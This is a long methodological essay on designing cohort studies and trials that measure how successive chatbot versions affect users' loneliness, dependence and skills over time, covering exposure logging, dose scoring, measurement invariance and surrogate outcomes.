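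Randomising access removes this problem, because nothing about a person then affects whether they get AI, but it doesn't stop the product from changing. Paskov and colleagues distinguish two cases. If an update reaches all participants together, the comparison between groups can remain sound, but it now measures the effect of a changing system over that period. If only some participants get the update, people in the same group receive different treatments, and the comparison may be biased. When researchers don't know who had which version, they may have to report a range of possible effects. *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption* (2025) gives a method for calculating this range.

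A surgical patient usually has one surgeon per operation, but someone who used ChatGPT throughout 2025 and 2026 used many versions in a row, and a slow harm could build up across them. Researchers can multiply each version's effect by its share of that person's use and add the results, but only if the effects add up and their order doesn't matter. If a flattering version gets someone into the habit of confiding in a chatbot, and the habit continues with a neutral successor, this method will wrongly attribute the later effects of the habit to the successor. In that case, researchers have to treat the whole sequence of versions as the exposure.

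Stating a result carefully makes it mostly clear which effect was studied. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes a template in which researchers state the population, the kind of AI access, the size of the change, the outcome, the comparison, the period, and where the finding may not apply. In studies of AI access, researchers should also report which versions people used and each version's share of use.

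### Testing a principle instead of a product

Researchers who build health apps faced a milder form of this problem years ago. Freezing an app for a long trial meant testing an outdated version with known faults, but improving it during the trial made it unclear what had been tested. *Trials of Intervention Principles* (Mohr, Schueller and colleagues, 2015) proposed testing the idea behind the app while letting the app itself change.

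Before the trial, the researchers write a principle statement describing what the app helps users do, which features provide that help, and what result the app is meant to achieve. Mohr and colleagues give the example of MyFitnessPal, an app for logging food and exercise. Its statement might have been that the app uses logging and charts to support goal-setting, self-monitoring and feedback, in order to promote weight loss and physical activity.

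Everything in the statement has to stay fixed, and the main outcome measures generally do too. The researchers may fix bugs and improve other features. Adding a barcode scanner to MyFitnessPal would be acceptable, because it only makes logging easier. Adding a social network probably would not be, because users might then lose weight through advice and pressure from friends, and the researchers could no longer tell whether goal-setting and feedback worked.

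For each proposed change, the researchers ask whether it would alter the statement or create another explanation for the results. They compare the new version with the first one as well as the previous one, because a series of harmless changes can add up to a different app. Sometimes they can keep the comparison with the control group valid by making the same change for that group. In the analysis, they treat the version as a moderator, a variable that can make the effect larger or smaller.

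The method was made for apps that are supposed to help, but parts of it also apply to unintended harms. A statement for a trial of AI companionship might read: "This trial tests whether a chatbot that expresses affection and remembers personal conversations makes adults who live alone lonelier over twelve months, compared with one that does neither." The statement remains true if the model gets better at mathematics during the trial, but not if the company removes the memory. If the company starts prompting lonely users to call a friend, the statement is still true, but the trial now tests companionship combined with a safeguard.

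The rest of Mohr and colleagues' method is harder to apply to ChatGPT. Their researchers decide when to change the app and can ask an outside panel first. Researchers studying ChatGPT usually learn about a change afterwards, if at all, so they can use the questions to classify updates but not to prevent them. Mohr and colleagues also expected changes to be mostly minor and infrequent, partly because of the cost, but OpenAI updates ChatGPT very differently.

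Designers of a health app also know how it is supposed to work, because they included the goal-setting on purpose. Nobody designed a chatbot to make people lonely, so researchers have to guess how it might happen and may guess wrong. For example, a trial of affectionate chatbots would have missed what Zhao and colleagues found among people who mostly used AI for practical tasks.

Usage also means something different for a companion chatbot than for a health app. When people rarely use a health app, that suggests a design fault and can prompt the team to improve the app. But heavy use of a companion chatbot may itself be a sign of harm, and a company that increases it may be making things worse.

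The equation Mohr and colleagues suggested would also need replacing. It multiplies the benefit of an ideal version by two factors between 0 and 1, one for how close the current version comes to the ideal and one for how fully the person uses it. A poor version can therefore reduce the benefit but never turn it into harm. Versions A and B in the earlier example have effects in opposite directions, so the equation can't describe them both. Mohr and colleagues offered it only as an illustration, and a simple fix is to give each version its own effect, positive or negative.

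The principle statement, the cumulative review of changes and the use of versions as moderators are all worth keeping for trait questions. They are less necessary for access questions, because changes to the product are part of the exposure being studied.

### When an update counts as a new exposure

Researchers should log every update they can detect, but they can't analyse each one as a separate treatment. Mohr and colleagues' questions suggest a rule for deciding which updates matter. The researchers set the thresholds before the study starts, and then count an update as a new exposure if it does any of the following:

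1. It adds, removes or substantially alters a feature named in the target question, or a safeguard aimed at the outcome.
2. It moves a trait named in the target question by more than a set amount on the behaviour profile. The comparison is with the version that began the current exposure, so that small steps add up.
3. It is followed by a large change in how people use the product, such as a rise of a fifth in average daily minutes that the season doesn't explain.

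A new name alone doesn't count as a change. For slow-acting harm, it also makes sense to require that the change last a minimum time, perhaps four weeks.

The trait threshold should depend on the smallest difference in outcome that would matter. Suppose earlier trials suggest that one extra point of relationship-seeking, on a ten-point scale, raises loneliness by 0.04 standard deviations, and the researchers care about differences as small as 0.02. The threshold is then half a point. At the average rate of increase Kirk and colleagues found, models would cross it in about six months.

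The rule gives mostly sensible results for ChatGPT. The June 2025 update that first let ChatGPT draw on free users' past chats would count in a study of attachment. The January 2026 cut in reasoning time probably would not, although it might count in a study of how much people rely on AI at work. The over-agreeable GPT-4o update of April 2025 would probably pass the trait test but fail the time limit, because OpenAI withdrew it after four days.

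The rule has several weaknesses. Setting the threshold requires an estimate of the trait's effect, which may be what the study is trying to find, so the first thresholds will be guesses based on short trials. Kirk and colleagues' curved results suggest that half a point may also matter more at one end of the scale than at the other. The behaviour profile covers only traits that someone thought to test. User complaints can reveal some of the others. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026), for example, used negative reviews to study how updates to social AI apps affected users' mental health. But users who enjoy flattery have little reason to complain when a model flatters them more.

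A strict rule also requires more data. If researchers split a trial with 1,000 people in each group evenly among four versions, the confidence interval around an estimate of 0.20 widens from 0.11–0.29 for the whole trial to about 0.02–0.38 for each version. Detecting differences between versions is even harder. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* estimates that testing whether an effect differs between conditions takes about four times the sample needed to test the main effect.

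Finally, researchers who have seen the outcomes could split or merge model versions until they get the result they want. Someone who hasn't seen the outcomes should therefore apply the rule for splitting and merging, and the researchers should publish the results with the versions both separated and combined.

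## Measuring what people were exposed to

Researchers can split results by model version, or weight each version's effect by its share of use, only if they know who used which version. Participants can't tell them most of this, since few people know which version they were using last March. Researchers therefore have to record it while the versions are still in service. They also have to record how the AI behaved, because "40 hours on GPT-5.2" will mean little to a reader in 2030 who can no longer try that model.

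### What to record

1. Log both time and messages. Someone typing may put five questions into one message, while someone speaking asks them one at a time, so message counts make voice users look like heavier users than they are.
2. Tag each session with its date, product, subscription plan, version label and settings, including voice or text, memory on or off, and any chosen personality. The date matters most. With a date and a plan, researchers can often work out the version later from release notes.
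3. Record the purpose of use. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to discuss their own emotional lives with a chatbot and others to debate British policy. By their own ratings, the first group came to rely on the chatbot more, by 8.6 points on a 100-point scale. Making the chatbot warmer raised reliance by only 2.7 points. The product's name is a poor guide to purpose, because people who turned to AI for company or emotional support mostly used general-purpose chatbots.
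4. Run the same behaviour tests on every version while it is live, through the app that people actually use. A test of the bare model would miss the system prompt and the safeguards. The results make up the version's behaviour profile.
5. Archive the chatbot's replies as well as the scores, and keep access to the model itself if the company allows it. Medical researchers freeze blood samples for the same reason, so that they can later test for something nobody had thought of when they took the blood.

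### How well people remember their own use

The cheapest way to measure use is to ask people, but their answers are inaccurate. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) pooled studies that compared people's self-reported use of phones, social media and other digital media with logs of their use. Across 66 comparisons covering 52,007 people, the correlation between the two measures was 0.38. If the logs are accurate, self-reports account for about 14% of the variation in actual use.

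Group averages were not much more accurate. Of 49 average estimates, three came within 5% of the logged figure, 23 were too high and 23 were too low. Questionnaires about "problematic use", which researchers often treat as a measure of heavy use, correlated only 0.25 with the logs.

Errors of this size make real effects hard to find. Suppose the true correlation between AI use and loneliness is 0.10. If people's errors are random, a study based on self-reports will find about 0.10 × 0.38 = 0.038. Detecting the smaller correlation takes roughly seven times as many participants (1 ÷ 0.38² ≈ 6.9).

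Systematic errors are worse than random ones, and Parry and colleagues think the evidence suggests that errors in self-reported use are systematic. In several studies, people's accuracy depended on how much they used the medium, and in one it depended on their wellbeing. If lonely people overestimate their AI use, a survey will show a link between AI use and loneliness even when there isn't one.

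None of this evidence is about chatbots, and three-quarters of the 66 comparisons were about phones. A conversation with a chatbot may be easier to remember than a glance at a phone, but AI use may be harder to count now that companies have put AI into search engines and office software. Logs can miss a second device or count a tab left open overnight as eight hours of use, and people may behave differently when they know that someone is tracking them. Logs are still the better default for measuring the amount of use, with self-reports covering what they can't record.

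### What company logs add

AI companies have the most detailed logs. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab wrote 25 classifiers, each of which uses a language model to answer a question about a conversation, such as whether the chatbot called the user by a pet name. Five broad classifiers looked for signs of problems such as loneliness or dependence, and the other 20 ran only if a related broad one came back positive. The team ran about 36 million classifications on more than three million conversations. Nobody read the conversations, and the team kept only the labels.

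With the logs, they could find people a survey would almost certainly miss. Anyone who ranked among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's advanced voice mode on any day joined the heavy-user group and stayed in it. ChatGPT had over 400 million weekly users at the time, so a random sample of a few thousand would probably have included none of them. Even among about 6,000 of these heavy users, most rarely set off most of the classifiers. But in the top tenth, emotional signs appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations. An average across all users could therefore hide any harm from emotional use.

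Because the labels carried user identifiers, Phang and colleagues could also follow the heavy users over about three months. Emotional use stayed steady or declined for most of them, but increased for a small group. The team could not tell whether the chatbot or something in these people's lives had caused the increase, because OpenAI doesn't have data on life events such as divorce.

The logs also lacked basic information such as users' gender and earlier experience with AI. To learn how people felt about ChatGPT, the team had to use a pop-up survey. It drew 4,076 answers, but only about 400 respondents had held enough of their conversations in English to be included in the comparison with the classifiers. The survey appeared only on the website, although voice mode was at first available only on phones. People who called ChatGPT a friend set off the classifiers more often, which is some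 evidence that the classifiers measure something real.

The study also suggests which settings to log. In an earlier sample of 398,707 conversations, most of the emotional signs were three to ten times as common in voice as in text. This may be because different people choose voice, but a study that mixed the two modes couldn't be used to investigate the difference. Among heavy users, by contrast, those who had given ChatGPT custom instructions looked much like those who hadn't.

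### Comparing the sources

Besides surveys and company data, researchers can use records that participants provide. Most large chatbots have a chat history that users can download and donate to researchers. Participants can also install a browser extension that records their visits to AI sites.

| Source | Accuracy | Who or what is missing | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Poor for amount of use; often the only source for purpose and feelings | Few people, but much detail | Low risk |
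| Donated chat histories | Good for times and text; version labels may be incomplete | Deleted chats, and people unwilling to share | High risk, including for friends and relatives whom users mention |
| Browser logging | Good for time on websites; usually can't identify the version | Phone apps, and people unwilling to install it | High risk if it records other browsing |
| Company data | Best for one product, including exact versions | Use of rival products, and most facts about the user's life | Analysis can run without human readers, but users may not know about it |

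Selection bias is probably the biggest problem with donated chats. Someone who has spent a year confiding in a chatbot has more to hide than someone who uses it for recipes, so the donors may underrepresent the people at greatest risk. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that users may reveal more in free text than they expected to when they consented.

One proposal is to protect people with techniques such as local differential privacy, in which software adds random noise to each person's data before anyone collects it. This works well for totals across a population. It is less suitable for measuring exposure, because a cohort study has to link each person's use to that person's outcome, and the noise would weaken that link just as poor memory does.

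Most studies would do better to leave the chat text where it is. If the participant consents, the company or software on the participant's computer could send researchers a list of sessions, with the length in minutes, model version, settings and classifier labels for each. Phang and colleagues published their classifier prompts, so outside researchers can already use them on donated chats. Researchers could use a short survey to find out why participants use the AI and which other AI products they use. A small group of volunteers could donate full transcripts so that researchers can check the labels.

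### What outside researchers can get

Researchers outside the companies have very little access. The main legal route is Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act. It lets vetted researchers request internal data from very large platforms and search engines if they are studying "systemic risks", which include risks to mental wellbeing.

The European Commission designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026, but as a search engine. The decision was based on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function each month, and Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that it is unclear whether the rules also cover ordinary chat. The Commission's designation of Snapchat covered the social network but not the messaging service. But OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems", and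 Vermeulen and Lemoine think chat could count as one. Researchers studying loneliness need the rules to cover chat, because that is the function people confide in.

OpenAI's new duties begin to apply in January 2027, so nobody has been able to test this yet. Experience with other companies suggests that getting data will take a while. The process opened in October 2025, and by May 2026 researchers had filed almost 50 requests without anyone getting data (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). In September the regulators had still not approved any, according to Bruns's notes on a talk by the researcher Katrin Weller (*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026). In Germany, researchers withdrew six of the eight applications the regulator had received by the end of 2025 (PPC Land, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring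 159.1 million users*, 2026).

Applicants must be affiliated with a research organisation and have a data management plan, an assessment of the privacy risks and strict security. They must also apply separately for each company's data and show that they can't get it elsewhere. They don't have to be based in the EU. The Irish regulator will decide on applications for ChatGPT data, because OpenAI's European headquarters are in Dublin.

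A separate provision is open to more researchers but covers only publicly accessible data, so it won't help much with private chats. In Britain, a taskforce that Amy Orben co-chaired found that researchers still face significant barriers to getting even social media data (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

A team starting a cohort study now should design it to work without company data obtained under Article 40. It can ask participants to export their histories every month and treat any company data that arrives later as a bonus. If the team does apply for that data, it should ask for dated records of version changes and of experiments that gave different users different versions, because outsiders can't reconstruct either from exports alone.

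### A trial that varied the dose

Session logs record how long people spent with each version, but not what the version was like. Kirk and colleagues' work on relationship-seeking best demonstrates how to measure that. It consisted of two trials. The larger one, with 2,028 people, is the four-week experiment that found no clear difference in loneliness between users of friendly and formal chatbots. In the other, 1,506 people had one session and were surveyed again after a month without further contact.

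Both trials randomized the chatbot's strength of relationship-seeking (one of five settings), whether it had a memory, and whether the participant discussed emotions or policy with it. Before the trials, 297 other people rated sample conversations. Their ratings of how warm and sociable the chatbot seemed rose linearly with the setting, while its replies stayed about as coherent, so the settings worked like doses of a drug.

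The warmer chatbots became less appealing over time. In the first session, participants found them 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, partly because people had come to like the colder chatbots more. The warmer chatbots also left people in a slightly better mood after each conversation, but this benefit shrank too. Participants never found them more helpful than the colder ones.

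Attachment, by contrast, increased over the month. Every week, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had ended. Their ratings rose by about 2 points a week across all settings, and faster with the warmer chatbots, even though they felt less and less understood. At the end of the month, 44% chose to stay, without extra pay, to say goodbye to the chatbot rather than leave immediately. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as after a single session. People who had used the warmer chatbots for a month were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in the future. A single session with a warmer chatbot had no such effect a month later.

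Kirk and colleagues interpret this as "wanting" diverging from "liking", as it does in addiction. They classified 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimate that one additional person develops this pattern for every 23 given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, or for every 11 among people who also discussed their emotions. These estimates are fairly fragile. The classification depends on the direction of each person's trend, not its size. Most of the rise in sadness also came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and some sadness at that point is weak evidence of addiction.

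The month of use brought no discernible psychosocial benefit. Emotional health differed by 0.00 standard deviations between the warmer and colder chatbots (interval −0.05 to 0.05), and social health by 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). People who discussed their emotions ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06. They did no worse than people who had only one session, so the conversations may have replaced something better without doing direct harm. That comparison is weaker because people weren't randomly assigned to one trial or the other.

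The intervals are narrow enough to make a large effect on emotional health unlikely at this dose. But the dose was only twenty conversations of five to ten minutes, or 100 to 200 minutes in total, which a heavy user can get through in a day. The trial is good evidence about how attachment starts, but it provides little evidence about the effects of hundreds of hours of use.

### Placing released models on the same scale

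Hardly anyone uses Llama-3.1-70B with a steering vector as a companion, so results that applied only to that model would be of limited interest. To connect the results to real products, Kirk and colleagues gave the same 100 test prompts to 100 released models and to Llama at each of the five settings. GPT-4.1 then scored every reply from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking, using the same written criteria. A released model that scores the same as Llama at a setting of 0.3 gets a value of 0.3.

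The trial links each setting to an amount of attachment, and the test links each model to a setting, so the trial's results can remain useful after the models in it are replaced. When a company releases a new model, researchers can run the prompts in a day and roughly predict how attached people will become, without another four-week trial. They can do the same for a model that is no longer available, provided someone saved its replies.

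The prediction still depends on the trait working the same way across models. The scores are also somewhat noisy because the team collected only one reply per prompt. And the scorer, GPT-4.1, is itself a commercial model that OpenAI can withdraw. If a later scorer is a little stricter, new models will look colder than old ones even if they aren't. Researchers can guard against this by having the new scorer rate the archived replies along with the new ones. Llama's weights are public, so anyone who has the steering vector can also produce new reference replies.

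A behaviour profile needs to include several traits, partly because traits tend to change together. When Kirk and colleagues increased relationship-seeking from −1.5 to +1.5, a wider range than they used in the trials, the model's score on a test of flattery rose from 37% to 89%. Some of the effects they attribute to relationship-seeking may therefore be due to flattery. A study that measured only one of the two traits could not separate their effects.

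### Adding up a person's exposure

With hours from the logs and scores from the tests, researchers can calculate a person's cumulative exposure to a trait:

dose = (hours on version 1 × its trait score) + (hours on version 2 × its trait score) + …

Take two people who each use AI for 150 hours, and a trait scored from 0 to 1.

| Person | Hours at 0.2 | Hours at 0.6 | Calculation | Dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
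| First | 100 | 50 | 100 × 0.2 + 50 × 0.6 | 50 |
| Second | 150 | 0 | 150 × 0.2 | 30 |

A study that counted only hours would treat the two people as identical. If the trait is harmful, the first person is at greater risk. More than half of that person's dose comes from a third of their hours.

The first person had 67% more exposure only if a score of 0 means none of the trait. On Kirk and colleagues' scale, 0 means Llama's ordinary behaviour, and some models score below it. Hours with a cold model would then cancel out hours with a warm one, which makes little sense. If we moved the zero point by adding 1 to every score, the doses would be 200 and 180, a difference of only 11%. The gap would still be 20, because both people have the same total hours. Researchers should put total hours and the dose into the analysis as separate variables, so that the estimated effect of the trait doesn't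 depend on where they put the zero.

The formula also treats an hour at 1.0 as twice as bad as an hour at 0.5, but attachment in the trial peaked at 0.5. Where a trial has found a curve like this, researchers can replace each score with the effect measured at that score. They also need to consider timing, since 150 hours in one month may have a different effect from 150 hours over three years. They should store each person's hours by version and month, not just the total, so that anyone with a better formula can recalculate the dose.

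### Job-exposure matrices

Occupational epidemiologists have dealt with a similar problem for decades. To study whether asbestos causes cancer, they need to know how much of it a worker breathed thirty years ago in a factory that may have closed. Nobody measured the air around each worker, and few workers could say how much asbestos they breathed, but most people can list the jobs they have held.

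Researchers who study workplace hazards build a job-exposure matrix, a table with a row for each job, often split by period, and a column for each hazard. Each cell gives the typical exposure level, estimated from old air measurements or expert judgement. For each worker, they multiply the level in each job by the years spent in it, then add up the results. Ten years at 2 fibres per millilitre of air gives 20 "fibre-years".

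For AI, the table's rows would be model versions, with separate rows for voice and text, and its columns would be traits. Every cohort study could use the same table, so each team wouldn't have to test every version itself. Researchers would only need to know which products their participants used, when, and for how many hours.

Another advantage of the method is that researchers don't have to ask participants what the AI was like. A person with cancer may search their memory for asbestos exposure harder than a healthy person would, and a person who feels hurt by a chatbot may remember it as more manipulative. A chatbot's warmth can also mislead people. In a study by Kirk and colleagues, participants whose chatbot had no memory rated it as more personalised if it was warm, by 13 points out of 100.

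The main weakness of a job-exposure matrix is that it assigns the same exposure to everyone in a job, although one welder may work by an open door and another in a ship's hull. If such differences are unrelated to other influences on the workers' health, they mostly make the estimate less precise without pushing it up or down. Among chatbot users, differences in exposure are more likely to be related to other influences on health.

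### Where the scores can mislead

Users can change how a chatbot behaves by talking to it. Kirk and colleagues tested this by asking for a different style halfway through a conversation, for instance by telling the chatbot to talk like a close friend. Models that followed ordinary written instructions about their style moved by about four points on the ten-point scale, and Llama without the steering vector was similarly easy to shift. At the rate they measured, the average released model took about four years to change that much. A version's score therefore describes its default behaviour, and some users will get something very different.

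If lonely people are more likely to ask a chatbot to act like a friend, the matrix will underestimate their exposure more than other people's, which will bias the results. Memory could make this error larger, because the chatbot can carry a style from one conversation into the next. In the trial, memory had little effect on attachment or wellbeing, which is mildly reassuring. But the trial's chatbot only had summaries of at most a month of short conversations, and some people now have years of history with ChatGPT.

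A model that answers a short test prompt sensibly may behave differently after 200 messages. Mitchell and colleagues cite work by Nicholls and colleagues, who found that accumulated context alone can lead models to give delusional responses. A profile based on short tests would miss this. Researchers can make the tests more realistic by cutting off donated conversations after 5, 50 and 200 messages and scoring each model version's next response.

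Some traits will also go untested because nobody thought of them. A profile that covers only flattery and warmth won't help if it turns out in 2029 that what matters is how often a chatbot suggests calling a friend. Researchers could still score that trait from archived transcripts, or run new tests if they kept access to the model. Transcripts are the more realistic option because they don't depend on the company behind the model.

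Researchers can also use donated transcripts to check the whole method. They can score the replies that a random subset of participants actually received and compare those scores with the ones the matrix assigned. If lonely participants got warmer replies than their version's score implies, researchers can use the size of the gap to correct everyone else's doses. The subset has to include heavy users, and researchers probably have to pay them well because they have the most private conversations to hand over.

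## Choosing outcomes and early warning measures

Once researchers know what people were exposed to, they need outcomes they can measure the same way in 2026 and 2031, even if AI changes. That favours old measures over new ones. For example, a loneliness questionnaire from the 1990s doesn't mention chatbots, which is mostly an advantage because its questions won't go out of date when chatbots change.

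### Questionnaires, tests and health records

Mitchell and colleagues recommend starting with validated scales, questionnaires that researchers have checked for consistency and against other evidence. On the UCLA Loneliness Scale, people rate how often they feel left out or lack companionship. On the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, they report how often they have had each of nine symptoms in the past two weeks.

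The loneliness scale and the PHQ-9 can both miss harm. The loneliness scale measures how people feel about their relationships, so a teenager who replaces her friends with a chatbot could score well for years. Researchers should also record how much time people spend with others, because results can depend on the measure, as they did in one study that followed people for a year. An annual PHQ-9 can miss a depression that starts in March and lifts by August.

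To measure loss of skill, researchers have to test people on the task without AI. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a trial at the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The quiz measured whether people had learned something new. Measuring the loss of an old skill also requires a test from before people started using AI. Even then, scores can rise because people have seen the test before, or fall because people who are used to AI don't make an effort without it.

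Health records contain diagnoses, prescriptions and hospital admissions. They don't depend on anyone's memory, and they cover the years before chatbots existed. But they leave out people who never see a doctor, and they measure help-seeking as well as illness. If a company updates its chatbot to send more distressed users to crisis services, the records may show more illness even though users are safer. Serious events are also rare. If one person in 1,000 is admitted for self-harm each year and AI use raises that by a fifth, a one-year study needs about 430,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

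A cheaper option is to have a language model estimate people's depression or loneliness from their chats. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such scores are weak approximations that apply only in specific contexts. The chatbot being studied also affects the scores, because one that draws people out will make them look more distressed even if they feel no worse.

### When a question changes its meaning

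Comparing scores across years requires measurement invariance, which means that people with the same true level of a trait give the same answers on average, regardless of their group or when they answer.

Take the statement "I rely too much on AI chatbots", from one of the existing dependence scales. Someone who agreed with it in 2024 was probably describing a personal habit. Suppose that by 2030 her employer has moved most of its work onto AI. She may now agree because she can't do her job without it. In the usual statistical model, the average answer to a question is:

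average answer = starting point + (weight × true dependence)

| Year | True dependence | Calculation | Average answer (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2 | 1.0 + 0.5 × 2 | 2.0 |
| 2030 | 2 | 1.6 + 0.5 × 2 | 2.6 |

The average has risen by 0.6 even though nobody has become more dependent. It could also fall, because people judge "too much" against what their colleagues do. If everyone uses AI all day, heavy use may stop seeming excessive.

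Researchers test invariance in steps, checking first that the same questions still group together, then that each has the same weight, and then that each has the same starting point. They can compare averages only if all the questions, or enough of them, pass all three checks. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (2026) reports that the LLM-D12, a dependence scale, has the same two-part structure in English and Arabic. That satisfies the first check, but it isn't enough to conclude that speakers of one language are more dependent, or that people in general have become more dependent since last year.

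These tests also need some questions whose meaning has stayed the same. If the meaning of every question shifts in the same way, the shift will look like a real change where there was none. To guard against this, researchers can describe the same fictional person every year, such as a woman who asks a chatbot before answering any message from her boyfriend, and have participants rate how dependent she is. If her ratings fall over time, people's standards have changed. Questions about concrete events should also keep their meaning longer than questions about "relying" on AI. For example, a survey could ask, "On how many nights last month did you lose sleep because you were talking to an AI?"

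### Whether people are "attached" or "addicted"

In psychology, being attached to a person means wanting to stay close to them, turning to them in distress, using them as a secure base for exploring the world, and suffering when separated from them, so fondness alone is not enough. Heavy use counts as addiction only when the user also loses control, lets the habit crowd out other parts of life, or continues despite real harm.

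In a critical review for *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and co-authors checked 12 studies of social robots and chatbots against these definitions. According to Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, the reviewers found that people form meaningful bonds with these machines, but that the studies did not show either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. The reviewers think involvement varies widely, with no single path from warm feelings to disorder.

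The review is only weak evidence that chatbots aren't addictive. The team had lost the records of its original searches and does not present the 12 studies as exhaustive. The studies date from 2025 or earlier, and some were about robots. We can't infer much about somebody who talks to a current model for six hours a day just because such a small and mixed set of studies didn't demonstrate addiction.

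Its complaint about loose labels is more convincing, and others share it. *People are not becoming “AIholic”* counts at least four scales for "ChatGPT addiction", all modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders. A scale built that way will produce addiction scores whether or not the addiction exists. An office worker who feels anxious when ChatGPT is down may just need it to meet a deadline. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that some scales may confuse this practical dependence with emotional dependence. The underlying evidence is also weak. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, assessed 22 empirical records on engagement with conversational AI and related forms of dependence, and rated 16 as lower-leverage evidence and the other six as moderate.

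There is still a good case for measuring dependence. Some users describe themselves as addicted. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) sorted the problems they found into escapist roleplay, pseudosocial companionship and "epistemic rabbit holes". Losing an AI companion can also be painful. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief Following the Alteration or Loss*, a systematic review, includes interviews with 25 Replika users that describe updates and glitches breaking people's trust and causing grief. These accounts can't show how common the problem is, but they show that it exists. A measure of dependence can be useful without corresponding to a diagnosis, as long as it predicts something that matters.

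It is unclear whether current scales do that. Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Chatbots and Addiction* describes research in which chatbot dependence correlated moderately with internet and smartphone dependence but only weakly with depression. The scales may partly measure a general tendency to overuse technology, so studies should measure that tendency as well. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults on average disagreed with the items on existing dependence scales. If most people score near the bottom, a scale may still identify severe cases, but it will be poor at detecting small differences among everyone else.

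*When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* proposes a more specific test. The test is whether difficulty adapting to changes in one particular AI relationship predicts lasting distress, beyond what general dependence on AI predicts. That would be especially useful to know when a company is about to withdraw a model.

For now, researchers should report loss of control, neglect of other activities, distress without the chatbot, and practical reliance as separate scores. The evidence doesn't yet support adding them up and calling everyone above some threshold "addicted".

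### Why a four-week score can mislead

Five years is a long time to wait for an answer when models change every ten weeks. Researchers could shorten the wait by using a surrogate outcome, an early measure that stands in for a later, more important one. Dependence after four weeks is a natural candidate. It takes a few minutes to measure, and it seems plausible that people who are dependent after a month will be worse off after three years.

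Heart doctors once had a surrogate at least as plausible. In the 1980s they knew that heart-attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, so many doctors prescribed them in the hope of preventing deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs saved lives. Researchers first gave patients the drugs, then randomly assigned those whose extra beats decreased to continue with a drug or take a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%).

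The extra beats predicted death, and the drugs suppressed them. But the drugs also caused fatal heart rhythm disturbances, which outweighed any benefit from suppressing the extra beats. A surrogate can therefore fail even when it predicts the outcome well in untreated people.

Four-week dependence would be a valid stand-in for later harm if the following held:

1. Among people who started out alike, those with higher scores at four weeks suffer more harm years later.
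2. Changes to a chatbot that raise or lower the score also raise or lower the later harm, by a predictable amount. Checking this takes several randomised trials with long follow-up, so that researchers can compare each trial's effect on the score with its effect on the harm.
3. Changes that leave the score alone also leave the later harm alone. Otherwise AI is causing harm by a route that the score doesn't capture.
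4. All of this stays true for new model versions.

CAST's surrogate met the first condition but failed the second. The second condition is untested for chatbots, since the planned studies that Mitchell and colleagues cite last twelve weeks at most. The third condition looks doubtful for loss of skill, because a programmer who hands all her debugging to AI can forget how to debug without feeling any attachment to the AI.

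Something like CAST could happen with chatbots. Suppose a company trains its model to cut long conversations short and remind users not to depend on it. Dependence scores fall, and the company announces that the model is safer. But some of those users had nobody else to talk to, and after two years they are lonelier than before. A score becomes less trustworthy as companies train their models to do well on it.

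Short trials have shown that a chatbot's style can affect how dependent users become on it, and these results can help researchers decide which versions or traits to study for longer. A high dependence score is a reason to keep following people, but a low score isn't enough to conclude that a model is safe.

### The colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence that AI erodes an existing skill comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an adenoma-detecting AI system in late 2021. Each doctor had done at least 2,000 colonoscopies. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the doctors had the AI, so the researchers could see how the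 same centres did without it.

| Period | AI | Colonoscopies | Patients with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months before | None | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after | On | 734 | 25.3% |

Adenoma detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. A change in patients' age or sex doesn't seem to explain the fall. The raw figures imply that the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 27%, compared with 31% in the adjusted analysis that HMP Global Learning Network summarises.

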